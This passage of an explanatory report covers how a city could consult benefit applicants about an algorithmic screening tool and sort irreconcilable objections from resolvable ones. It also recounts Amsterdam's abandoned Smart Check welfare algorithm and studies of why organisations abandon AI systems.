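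- whether it is as accurate for applicants as for other residents
- whether simulated opinions change in the same way as real ones after a briefing and discussion
- how close its errors are to the natural limit, since real people don't always give the same answer twice.

Simulations have done poorly on some of these checks, as in the comparison with South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll. Anthis and colleagues say their invented people aren't meant to forecast human behaviour accurately. When agents for these people discussed open-ended policies, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because everyone already agreed. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to have the agents divide a fixed budget instead. A city that tested its tool through open-ended discussions like these might wrongly conclude that nobody objects.

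Even a simulation that passed every check would be hard to rely on, because the city can validate it only on questions real people have already answered, and a new tool raises new ones.

Simulated participants can still help with preparation. The city could use them to find confusing wording in a survey or to draft a list of possible objections for real applicants to correct. Facilitators could also practise on them. *Agora* (2026), for example, uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus.

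Simulations can't give consent, however accurate they are. To consent to the tool, an applicant has to know what the city is proposing and be free to refuse. A simulation can at best predict her answer. Predicting that she would sign a contract doesn't bind her to it, and she might change her mind after reading the terms.

A real panel can't consent for absent residents either, but its members can raise objections that nobody predicted, and they will live with the result. An agent that a person has chosen and instructed is a harder case, because people do authorise lawyers and proxies to act for them. Such an agent could reasonably speak for someone in a discussion, as long as they can see what it said and overrule it before the city counts them as agreeing.

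### Which method to use

For **a small local tool**, such as the city's, detailed input matters more than the number of participants. The city should first interview about a dozen applicants and caseworkers, then hold two panels of about 15 people with extra seats for applicants. After that, it should ask as many applicants as possible to vote on the resulting options, including not building the tool. If the tool would affect only a few hundred people, the city can invite all of them. Pairwise comparisons are worth the effort only if residents have accepted the tool and the city needs a rule for ranking files.

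**A national service** affects too many kinds of people for one panel to represent. Its organisers should hold panels in several regions and compare the objections. They should then use a deliberative forum to test how common these objections are, with a control group and enough affected people to analyse separately. A final panel can examine any large split. The whole process could cost millions of euros, so it makes most sense for services that people can't avoid, such as tax or benefits.

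**A general-purpose model**, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no clear list of affected people, and its developer can't foresee every use. Forums in several countries can address specific choices, such as whether the model should remember past conversations. A platform like Polis can collect principles for the model's behaviour, and panels can study the riskiest uses. These methods don't cover what other organisations later do with the model. If the city builds its screening tool on a model the public helped shape, it still has to consult its own applicants.

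## Telling irreconcilable disagreement from disagreement that can be resolved

Whichever method the city uses, some people will probably still oppose the benefit-screening tool. Some may have answered in a hurry or have the facts wrong. Others may dislike a feature that the developers could remove, or believe that no government should score its citizens. A survey records all of these people's answers as "no", so the city needs to ask further questions to tell their reasons apart.

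Suppose the city asks 200 benefit applicants whether it should use a version of the tool in which a caseworker reviews every flag, and 80 say no. The city can then test the possible causes of the disagreement in order. The last column gives invented figures for how many opponents might remain after each test.

| Possible cause | Test | Opponents left |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask the same question on other days | 75 |
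| Misunderstanding or disputed facts | Provide evidence on the disputed point and ask again | 60 |
| Objection to one design | Offer a version without the feature people object to | 36 |
| Conflict of interest | Offer to compensate people for what they would lose | 30 |
| Different weights on shared values | Ask how accurate the tool would have to be | 18 |
| Refusal on principle | Ask whether people would accept a tool that made no mistakes | 18 |

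The order helps prevent mistakes. For example, an applicant who wrongly believes the tool stops payments by itself might reject compensation for a loss she would never suffer, so the city should correct the belief before offering compensation. The city also needs to ask the supporters again whenever the proposal changes, because a change that satisfies an opponent may lose a supporter.

### Noise

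In the repeated kidney surveys, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Suppose two people hold the same view and each independently departs from it with probability *e*. They disagree when exactly one of them departs from it, which has the probability

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Two residents with identical priorities could give different answers to 11% of pairs of applications when *e* is 0.06, and to 32% when *e* is 0.20, as it is for the hardest pairs. So if the city finds that residents disagree on 30% of the hardest pairs, it has no evidence yet that their values differ.

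The city should use the rate from its own repeated questions, because people may be more or less consistent when answering a yes-or-no question about the tool than when choosing between two patients. The measured rate will be slightly too low, because a person's "usual" answer is the one they gave more often.

Noise may change who appears to oppose the tool more than it changes how many people do. Suppose 75 of the 200 applicants really oppose the tool, and everyone answers against their own view 10% of the time. On average, 80 people will say no: about 67 of the opponents and about 13 of the 125 supporters. If the city interviews all 80, about one in six will have no settled objection to explain.

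If a share *p* of all answers are "no" and each person answers against their own view with probability *e*, the city can estimate the true share of opponents as (p − e) ÷ (1 − 2e). Here, that is (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, or 75 people. To identify them, the city has to ask more than once. Even a supporter who answers against her own view 20% of the time has only a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of saying no three times in a row. If a large group says no on three separate days, such errors are not enough to explain it.

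### Misunderstandings and disputed facts

People with the same values can want opposite things because they expect different results. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia, and divides the people involved into three groups.

| Group | Main concern | Belief about the road | Preference |
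|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | It helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment, for example by drawing attention to the region | Keep it |

Preservationists and Optimists both care most about the environment, so evidence about the road's effects could lead them to agree, but it might not change a Pragmatist's mind.

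A citizens' jury of 12 people considered five options for the track, from sealing it to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the track, partly because they had come to doubt that it did much for the community. The jury moved towards agreement on an extreme option rather than a compromise. The city shouldn't assume that well-informed residents will settle on a caseworker's review just because it lies halfway between full automation and no tool.

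To test whether a disagreement is factual, the city can ask each opponent what they expect the tool to do and what evidence would change their mind. It should then provide that evidence and ask again. In the example, 15 applicants drop their objection when a test shows that the tool wrongly flags one honest applicant in 50, not one in five as they had feared. If someone would give the same answer whatever the test showed, the error rate is not their main reason.

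Sometimes the evidence can't settle a disagreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of people who live near toxic pollution and report illnesses that statistical studies usually fail to confirm. Each side can still accept that the other's belief is reasonable to hold, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call epistemic meta-consensus. They might then agree on precautions without agreeing on the size of the risk. Similarly, applicants may describe wrongful investigations that don't appear in the developer's accuracy figures. Both sides might agree to a trial in which the tool scores past files and nobody acts on the scores.

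Dryzek and Niemeyer would disregard a claim supported only by research that partisans funded or conducted. This would exclude accuracy figures that only the tool's developer had checked. The precaution is reasonable, but it would be better to have someone independent repeat the test, since an interested party can be right.

### Objections to one design

Before redesigning anything, the city should ask opponents, "If we changed this, would you accept the tool?" Someone who says no has a further objection, and the city should find out what it is. In the example, 24 applicants would accept a version in which no payment stops until a caseworker has spoken to the applicant. The city should write that condition into the proposal and ask the 24 again, because people can't judge a vague promise to add safeguards.

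People sometimes accept a proposal they still object to. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that people often join a mediation because they fear what will happen without one. Environmentalists may agree to "responsible development" because they expect irresponsible development otherwise, although they would still prefer none. An applicant who thinks the city will buy the tool anyway may accept the new version for the same reason. The city should ask her to choose between that version and no tool, and make clear that both are real options.

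### Conflicts of interest

Some people may oppose the tool because it would harm them while benefiting others. If a wrongful flag delays an applicant's payment and she has to pay a late fee on her rent, the city could reimburse her for the fee and add a fixed sum for her trouble. If she then accepts the tool, the conflict was mainly about who pays for its mistakes.

Compensation has to go to the person who was harmed. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013), a philosophical survey of how values can conflict, cites John Rawls's argument that a benefit to one person can't compensate another for a hardship. For example, lower taxes for everyone else would not make up for an applicant's missed rent.

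Sometimes no payment can make up for what a person loses. Chang calls values non-substitutable when a gain in one can't compensate for a loss in another. For example, someone who takes an exciting job in a distant city still loses time with close friends, even if the move was the right choice. Similarly, a caseworker who values her professional judgement may feel that a pay rise doesn't make up for having to follow the scores.

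This test can go wrong in two ways. A refusal may mean only that the offer was too small, so the city should try more than one amount. An acceptance may mean only that the person needs the money, a serious concern with applicants for income support. The city could also ask people who accept whether they think the arrangement would be fair to other applicants. Those who say no have agreed to a payment but still object to the tool.

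### Different weights on shared values

By this point, the remaining opponents know how the tool works and have turned down the available changes and payments. They may still share the supporters' values but rank them differently. For example, an applicant and a taxpayer may both want fair hearings and accurate payments, but the applicant may care more about the hearings.

If the philosopher Isaiah Berlin is right, two well-informed and reasonable residents can disagree about the tool without either being mistaken. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he questions the old belief that all rational aims fit together, so that people conflict only when they reason badly. He goes further in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, writing that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together" and that every choice may involve an irreparable loss. Officials may therefore be wrong to treat such residents as confused.

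Philosophers often call such values incommensurable, but Chang shows that the word has several meanings. Three of them matter here:

- **Incompatible** values can't both be fully realised. This is the meaning Berlin had in mind. For example, justice may require a punishment when mercy recommends forgiveness.
- **Incommensurable** values, in the sense Chang recommends, have no common unit of measurement. Nobody can say how many euros a fair hearing is worth.
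- **Incomparable** options can't be ranked against each other at all.

People can compare options without a common unit. A resident can rank fair hearings above savings without giving either a number. So when someone says that you can't put a price on dignity, the city should still ask which version of the tool she finds least bad.

Chang also describes values that outrank others only up to a threshold. Someone might refuse to risk wrongful investigations for any amount of savings when the error rate is 10%, but be willing to consider the savings when it is 1%. The city can test for such thresholds by asking each opponent whether they would accept the tool if it wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants, then 5%, 1% and none. In the example, 12 of the remaining 30 opponents would accept some error rate that the current tool can't reach, so they might support a better one. The other 18 would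 refuse even a tool that made no mistakes.

The city should also find out whether each side accepts the other's values as legitimate, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call normative meta-consensus. They cite psychological research finding that people mostly agree on which basic values are legitimate but disagree about their priority. No participant in the Bloomfield Track study was hostile to either the environment or the community. Many had thought that helping one must harm the other, but after deliberating they saw more ways to serve both.

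One way to check whether a disagreement comes from misunderstanding is to ask an applicant to explain why a taxpayer supports the tool, and ask the taxpayer whether the explanation is fair. The two then swap roles. If both succeed, they probably understand each other and disagree about priorities. Public arguments are less reliable evidence, because campaigners on both sides have a motive to portray their opponents' values as illegitimate.

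### Whether discussion makes rankings more orderly

People can also agree on what a dispute is about while wanting different outcomes. The four options from the voting example can be ordered from most automation to least: the tool decides (A), a caseworker reviews its flags (B), AI only helps applicants (C), and no AI (N). A ranking is **single-peaked** on this line if the person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, B, C, A, N is single-peaked, but A, N, B, C is not.

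If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and the median person's favourite beats every other option. All 100 residents in the voting example meet this condition, and the median resident's favourite is B. But the 30 who put N first don't approve of B. Single-peaked rankings therefore show that people see the choice in a similar way, but not that they could all live with the result.

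List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion makes rankings more orderly. They used nine deliberative polls in which participants had ranked options on 13 issues. For each issue, they looked for the line that fitted the most people and calculated

S = people whose rankings are single-peaked on that line ÷ all participants

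S rose by 0.10 on average, so about 10 more people in every 100 fitted a single line after deliberating. The increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received. The table gives average percentages, with changes in percentage points. The "better informed" participants are the half who scored higher on factual questions at the end.

| Public attention before the poll | Example | Fit one line, before → after | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
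|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues) | How towns should share tax revenue | 49% → 63% | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | Goals for electricity supply | 31% → 42% | +13 | +10 |
| High (3 issues) | The future of the British monarchy | 75% → 74% | +8 | −11 |

The knowledge columns leave out three of the low-attention issues because they had too few factual questions. The percentages in different rows are also hard to compare, because at least two-thirds of people will always fit some line when there are only three options and no ties. All three high-attention issues had three options. When List and colleagues roughly adjusted for this, the increase still appeared only on the low-attention issues.

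An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that discussion caused the change. Half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and the local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In both groups, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came during the session on that subject. The evidence on knowledge is weaker, because people who end up well informed may differ from the others in many ways.

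Rankings became more orderly even though people did not come to agree on the best option. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll on electricity, 72% of participants with a clear first choice initially chose conservation. After deliberating, only 35% did, and the rest were spread over coal, gas, wind and solar. People had probably agreed at first because they hadn't thought much about the alternatives. If support for the city's tool drops in the same way after a briefing, the briefing may have revealed an existing disagreement.

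Discussion can also harden positions. The New Zealand jury on assisted dying became more polarised. On the three high-attention issues above, the less-informed participants' rankings became less orderly. A benefits algorithm that few residents have heard of is probably more like tax sharing than the monarchy. If a local scandal has drawn attention to the algorithm, the city should expect less from a weekend of discussion, especially if participants learn little.

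Orderly rankings may also have an unwelcome cause. In 1999, a deliberative poll asked Australians to rank a republic with an elected president, a republic with a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Their rankings were already fairly orderly before they deliberated. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest this was because a campaign against a "politician's republic" had persuaded people to judge the options by how elitist they seemed. After deliberating, participants mainly ranked the options from republican to monarchist, and the share whose first choice was the appointed president rose from 21% to 64%. The city should therefore ask people why they ranked the options as they did, even when the rankings fit on one line.

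### Refusal on principle

In the example, 18 applicants would refuse a tool that made no mistakes. This could be because, as Berlin writes, people want recognition as individuals and resent being treated as "a statistical unit without identifiable, specifically human features". A more accurate fraud score won't satisfy someone who objects for this reason.

People with opposed principles can sometimes agree on what to do. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met regularly with a mediator. The participants included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The activists saw AIDS as a matter of public health, and the Christians saw it as a moral issue. Neither side changed its values, but they came to accept that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views.

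They then agreed on a set of measures that included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. The underlying conflict remained. An argument began afterwards over whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

Colorado could adopt both measures, but the city can't both score applicants and not score them. The closest equivalent is to let each applicant choose to have only a caseworker read her file. This might satisfy people who don't want to be scored themselves, if caseworkers don't treat the choice as a sign of fraud. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the city shouldn't score anyone. The city should offer this choice along with the other design changes before it classifies anyone's objection as a refusal on principle.

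Political philosophers disagree about how much agreement to expect in such cases. Dryzek and Niemeyer summarise several of their arguments:

- **Rawls** accepted that people will always hold different religious and moral doctrines. He hoped they could support the same basic principles, each for their own moral reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. But people who support a principle for different reasons may apply it differently. Two residents could both believe in fair hearings, yet one might accept a score with a right of appeal while the other accepts no score.
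- **Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson** ask people to give reasons that their opponents could accept. "It will lower my taxes" fails this test, but "the money should reach the people entitled to it" probably passes. Dryzek and Niemeyer think that Gutmann and Thompson go too far when they also prescribe answers to particular disputes, such as abortion.
- **Cass Sunstein** describes agreements on an action between people who don't share a reason for it. A civil-liberties campaigner might want more caseworkers to avoid scoring anyone, and a taxpayer might want them to catch more errors. Rawls would probably consider such an agreement fragile, but mediators say that they have seen many of them last.
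- **Chantal Mouffe** distrusts the search for a rational consensus because it can hide the power that some people have over others. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries with legitimate views, not as enemies, and to keep political values open to challenge.

Mouffe's argument is a useful warning about the tests in this section. Officials could use them to wear down applicants until the last few give up, and then report a consensus. Continued opposition doesn't mean a consultation has failed. But as Dryzek and Niemeyer point out, her view is little help to a council that has to decide by a deadline.

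Even Mouffe considers a position illegitimate if it requires some people to be subordinate to others. A taxpayer who wants claimants to find the process humiliating may never agree with them, but that disagreement gives the city no reason to compromise with him.

### Software that looks for value conflicts

The city can't interview everyone in a large consultation, so it may want software to find the groups whose values differ. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with data from 876 people in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation. The test started from estimates of how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and which values they thought relevant to each policy. The software then searched for groups whose members could share one set of priorities without anyone moving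 too far from their own.

The number of groups depends on how much difference the software is set to tolerate. At the strictest of four settings, it found 45 groups, many with only one member. At the other three, it found eight, three and one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups, in which one group's favourite policy was another's least favourite. That contrast would be worth following up in interviews, but the number of groups is weak evidence of how many conflicts are irreconcilable. The researchers calculated the settings from the differences between participants. The method also allows the city to base them on how much people say they would be willing to concede.

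Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, analysed the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each picked between two routes nine times. A single set of priorities for everyone matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. With three groups, which mainly cared about comfort, time and cost, this rose to 84.5%, or about one more correct choice for every three travellers. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the software put each traveller in whichever group fitted best.

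The groups made some sense, since business travellers were much more common in the group that cared about time. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had decided in advance that the relevant values were time, cost and comfort. Software set up like this for the city could miss an objection to being scored at all, because it can only divide people by the values someone has given it.

Language models can search transcripts for values that nobody listed beforehand. *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested three small models on six invented discussions about public safety. The best combination of model and instructions had an F1 score of 0.58 out of 1 against a list that two people had agreed on. F1 combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of correct answers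 it finds.

Conflicts between values seem to be especially hard to find. When Singh refined the instructions on parliamentary debates with another small model, the final F1 score for these conflicts was only 0.17. About seven in eight of the conflicts the model reported were wrong, and it missed about three-quarters of the real ones. It repeatedly mistook a single speaker's indecision for a conflict between people.

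The best models in 2026 are far more capable than the ones Singh tested and would probably do better. But the two people who wrote the list also disagreed at first, with an F1 score of only about 0.50 between them. A better model can't remove that uncertainty about what counts as a value conflict. The city could use a model to suggest passages for people to read, but it should ask the speakers whether the model has identified their objection correctly.

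### What the tests can establish

No method can prove that a conflict is irreconcilable, because the city can't try every design and someone may later find a fact or a compromise that nobody had considered. The history of incommensurability offers a precedent. The Pythagoreans, who discovered it, were shocked that no ratio of whole numbers could express the diagonal of a square with sides one unit long. Chang notes that mathematicians now put the side and the diagonal on a single scale, the real numbers.

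The city can show only that particular attempts to resolve the conflict failed, so it should not report that "applicants and taxpayers have irreconcilable values". In the example, it could report that 18 of 200 applicants rejected the tool on three separate days and again after seeing the test results. It would add that these 18 turned down a guarantee against stopped payments, the option of having only a caseworker read their files, and two offers of compensation, and that they would refuse even a tool that made no mistakes.

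The commitments the city publishes beforehand should include a list of the ways it will try to resolve a disagreement. Otherwise, officials who want the tool could keep proposing new versions until its opponents stop replying, and officials who don't want it could declare the conflict irreconcilable after one bad meeting.

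## What happened when affected people asked for a project to stop

In March 2022, a council representing Amsterdam's benefit recipients advised officials to stop developing Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials continued for another 20 months and tried the algorithm on real applicants before ending the project. Journalists later obtained Smart Check's code and results. The algorithm closely resembles the benefit-screening tool in the earlier examples.

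### What Amsterdam wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and the investigation may delay her payment. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

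Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. They projected that the algorithm would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. They also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

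Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts produced a score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public description in the Algorithm Register, an investigator would check every flagged application and another employee would make the final decision.

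### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. Officials presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, explained the algorithm's purpose, data and bias analysis, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told journalists that "everyone was against it."

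Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) presents the council's input as valuable to the design, but in March 2022 the council advised officials to stop. It argued that treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, and that using personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that Amsterdam was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

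The developers used the council's feedback to remove age and other variables that could introduce bias. Officials rejected the main recommendation, which they could do because the council was only advisory. Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, so the main opposition came from the group that spoke for applicants.

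Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right that no redesign would have won the council over, since it objected to processing so much personal data, and almost any version would have done that. But the council gave specific reasons, and the developers accepted one of them by removing the variables. The council stopped taking part after about six months, so its advice doesn't show what members would have thought of the final version.

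The affected people largely agreed with one another, and their conflict was with the officials. A better voting rule or more discussion among recipients would have made little difference, because the council's view was already clear and officials could overrule it.

The council could not speak for all recipients, who numbered about 35,000 by the end of 2024. Some of them might have welcomed an algorithm that reduced the number of investigations. Van der Vliet said council members had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

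### The bias tests

In May 2022, Amsterdam tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports used the results to compare applicants with and without Dutch nationality in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
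| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Lighthouse explains that when groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. Choosing a measure is therefore partly a question of values, and it could have been useful to consult applicants about it.

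Officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Amsterdam ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

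The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed it. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the change had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

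Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, criticised the whole approach, arguing that balancing errors between two nationality groups would not protect people who belonged to several groups, such as women with a migration background. Checking every combination would be difficult because each contains fewer people.

The elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt officials were informing councillors rather than asking them to decide. The Participation Council had complained about a lack of democratic control a year earlier.

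### Two accounts of the pilot

The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the 2023 pilot. Amsterdam says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse says it ran from June to August. Their accounts of the results differ much more.

| | Amsterdam's account | The journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method | No better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation |
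| Wrongful flags | Fewer | More investigations, with almost no change in the share that found a problem |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The two accounts of wrongful flags can't both be right if they use the same comparison. If investigators find a problem in half of their cases, going from 100 investigations to 140 raises the number of people they wrongly investigate from 50 to 70.

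The journalists' account has better support than the city's. Lighthouse published its methods and worked from totals that Amsterdam had calculated, whereas Openresearch.amsterdam gives the city's conclusions without figures. Lighthouse acknowledges that when Amsterdam reran the analysis, it couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

The pilot's design made any comparison difficult. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so there was no simultaneous comparison with the old method. But according to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, Amsterdam had no equivalent of a forum's control group and could compare the pilot only with earlier caseworker decisions on different applications.

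Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Amsterdam could have raised the cut-off fairly easily, but that might not have removed the bias.

The journalists could be right about the size of the gap between women and men, and Amsterdam could still be right that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. De Koning said the team could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

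### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that Amsterdam hadn't shown the algorithm to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because he couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. A committee of the elected council discussed the evaluation in February 2024 and held a technical session in March. On 17 April, councillors agreed with the alderman's decision.

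Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the development phase and notes that councillors' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. Participation clearly affected the variables, but its effect on the decision to stop is unclear because the alderman also had de Zwart's advice and the pilot results by then. Van der Vliet said possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the Participation Council had opposed the pilot. Even if the council's fears later proved reasonable, that does not settle whether officials should have stopped in 2022.

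Amsterdam estimates that it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then returned the screening to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found bias in their decisions too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their investigation.

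The Participation Council, which raised the objections, no longer exists, so it can't check what Amsterdam does next. The elected council repealed the ordinance governing the Participation Council, following a proposal of 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). That proposal came only weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

### How organisations come to abandon AI systems

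Amsterdam stopped unusually early compared with other publicly recorded cases. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a crowdsourced database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had stopped building or using. Organisations had abandoned 85% of these after deployment, 5% during a pilot and 5% (about five systems) at the proposal stage.

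Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of these decisions. Chappidi and Singh count 48 cases in their text and 45 in their summary table, and some of their other totals also differ. The feedback was often public backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or investigative reporting, so these counts are weak evidence of how often an organisation asks people for their views beforehand and stops because of the answers.

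Ethical concerns such as discrimination or privacy contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. This is partly because the cases came from an incident database, to which people add systems that appear to have caused harm. A project that engineers quietly dropped because the data were poor would rarely appear there.

To find such projects, Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 practitioners whose responses they analysed described 12 abandoned projects, five that their organisations had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped, and 23 that the respondents considered suitable. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects had reached deployment.

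The reasons also differed from those in the database. Respondents described 17 projects that organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have. Fourteen of these involved development problems such as poor data, nine involved a lack of resources, eight involved stakeholder feedback and only three involved ethical concerns. Most respondents said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to go ahead. One respondent had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client wanted an AI product.

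This survey is too small to show how common each reason is. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through professional networks, and half of them were in the United States. Respondents also gave their own view of why a project stopped, which their managers or the affected people might dispute. Still, the contrast with the database makes it likely that organisations abandon many projects before the public hears of them, often for practical reasons.

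Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied how campaigns against particular algorithms develop. Of their 40 cases, 24 had ended in abandonment, mostly after deployment. They chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 60% is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. They divide a typical campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists or may cause harm.
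2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example by testing it or requesting public records.
3. **Dissemination:** they publicise what they found.
4. **Dialogue:** the organisation answers its critics, or tries to discredit them.
5. **Decision:** the organisation repairs, keeps or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. **Death:** the organisation phases out the algorithm and deals with its past effects, if it does so at all.

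Decisions often came shortly after publicity. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to stop it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Projects were less likely to be abandoned when critics and organisations handled the dispute in private. Publicity may put effective pressure on officials, but private successes are also harder for researchers to find.

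Organisations were quicker to drop consumer products than systems that governments used to make decisions about people. Users can see a chatbot's mistakes and leave, while a benefit applicant may not know that an algorithm has scored her. Lawsuits took years. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home-care benefits.

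In most of the cases where an organisation abandoned a deployed algorithm, it did not review the algorithm's past decisions. For example, employers did not rescreen rejected job applications. People who object before deployment can prevent harmful decisions, but those who object later may get the system withdrawn without having the decisions already made about them corrected.

### Abandoned systems that return

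A decision to stop may cover only one place, one version or a few years. After Palo Alto and other cities dropped the predictive policing company PredPol, public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of US cities. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property and kept versions of its algorithms. Johnson and colleagues call this "reincarnation". They counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer had dropped it, so their total of 24 abandoned systems includes one that other customers still used.

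Chappidi and Singh were stricter and excluded systems that an organisation had brought back. One of their examples is Malta, which stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Many practitioners in their survey also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, for instance when staff had more time.

Missouri's algorithm for deciding who qualifies for publicly funded home care shows that a plan can return after consultation. Legal-aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed version would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues cite the algorithm as an example of how early publication can lead officials to abandon a system before it does harm. But the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services (2024) describes several further drafts, stakeholder feedback and new criteria adopted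 in October 2021. The department planned to use only the new algorithm.

The revision didn't satisfy the critics. The public radio station KBIA (2024) reported in October that advocates had been raising concerns with the state for about two years. One legal-aid client, a 70-year-old stroke survivor who received 40 hours of paid help a week, was going to lose her eligibility. Upturn's *Calculated Need*, a report on home-care algorithms in five US jurisdictions, calls such algorithms "subjective political tools" and recommends that advocates fight for a different system of care. People who take that view are unlikely to accept a new version of the formula.

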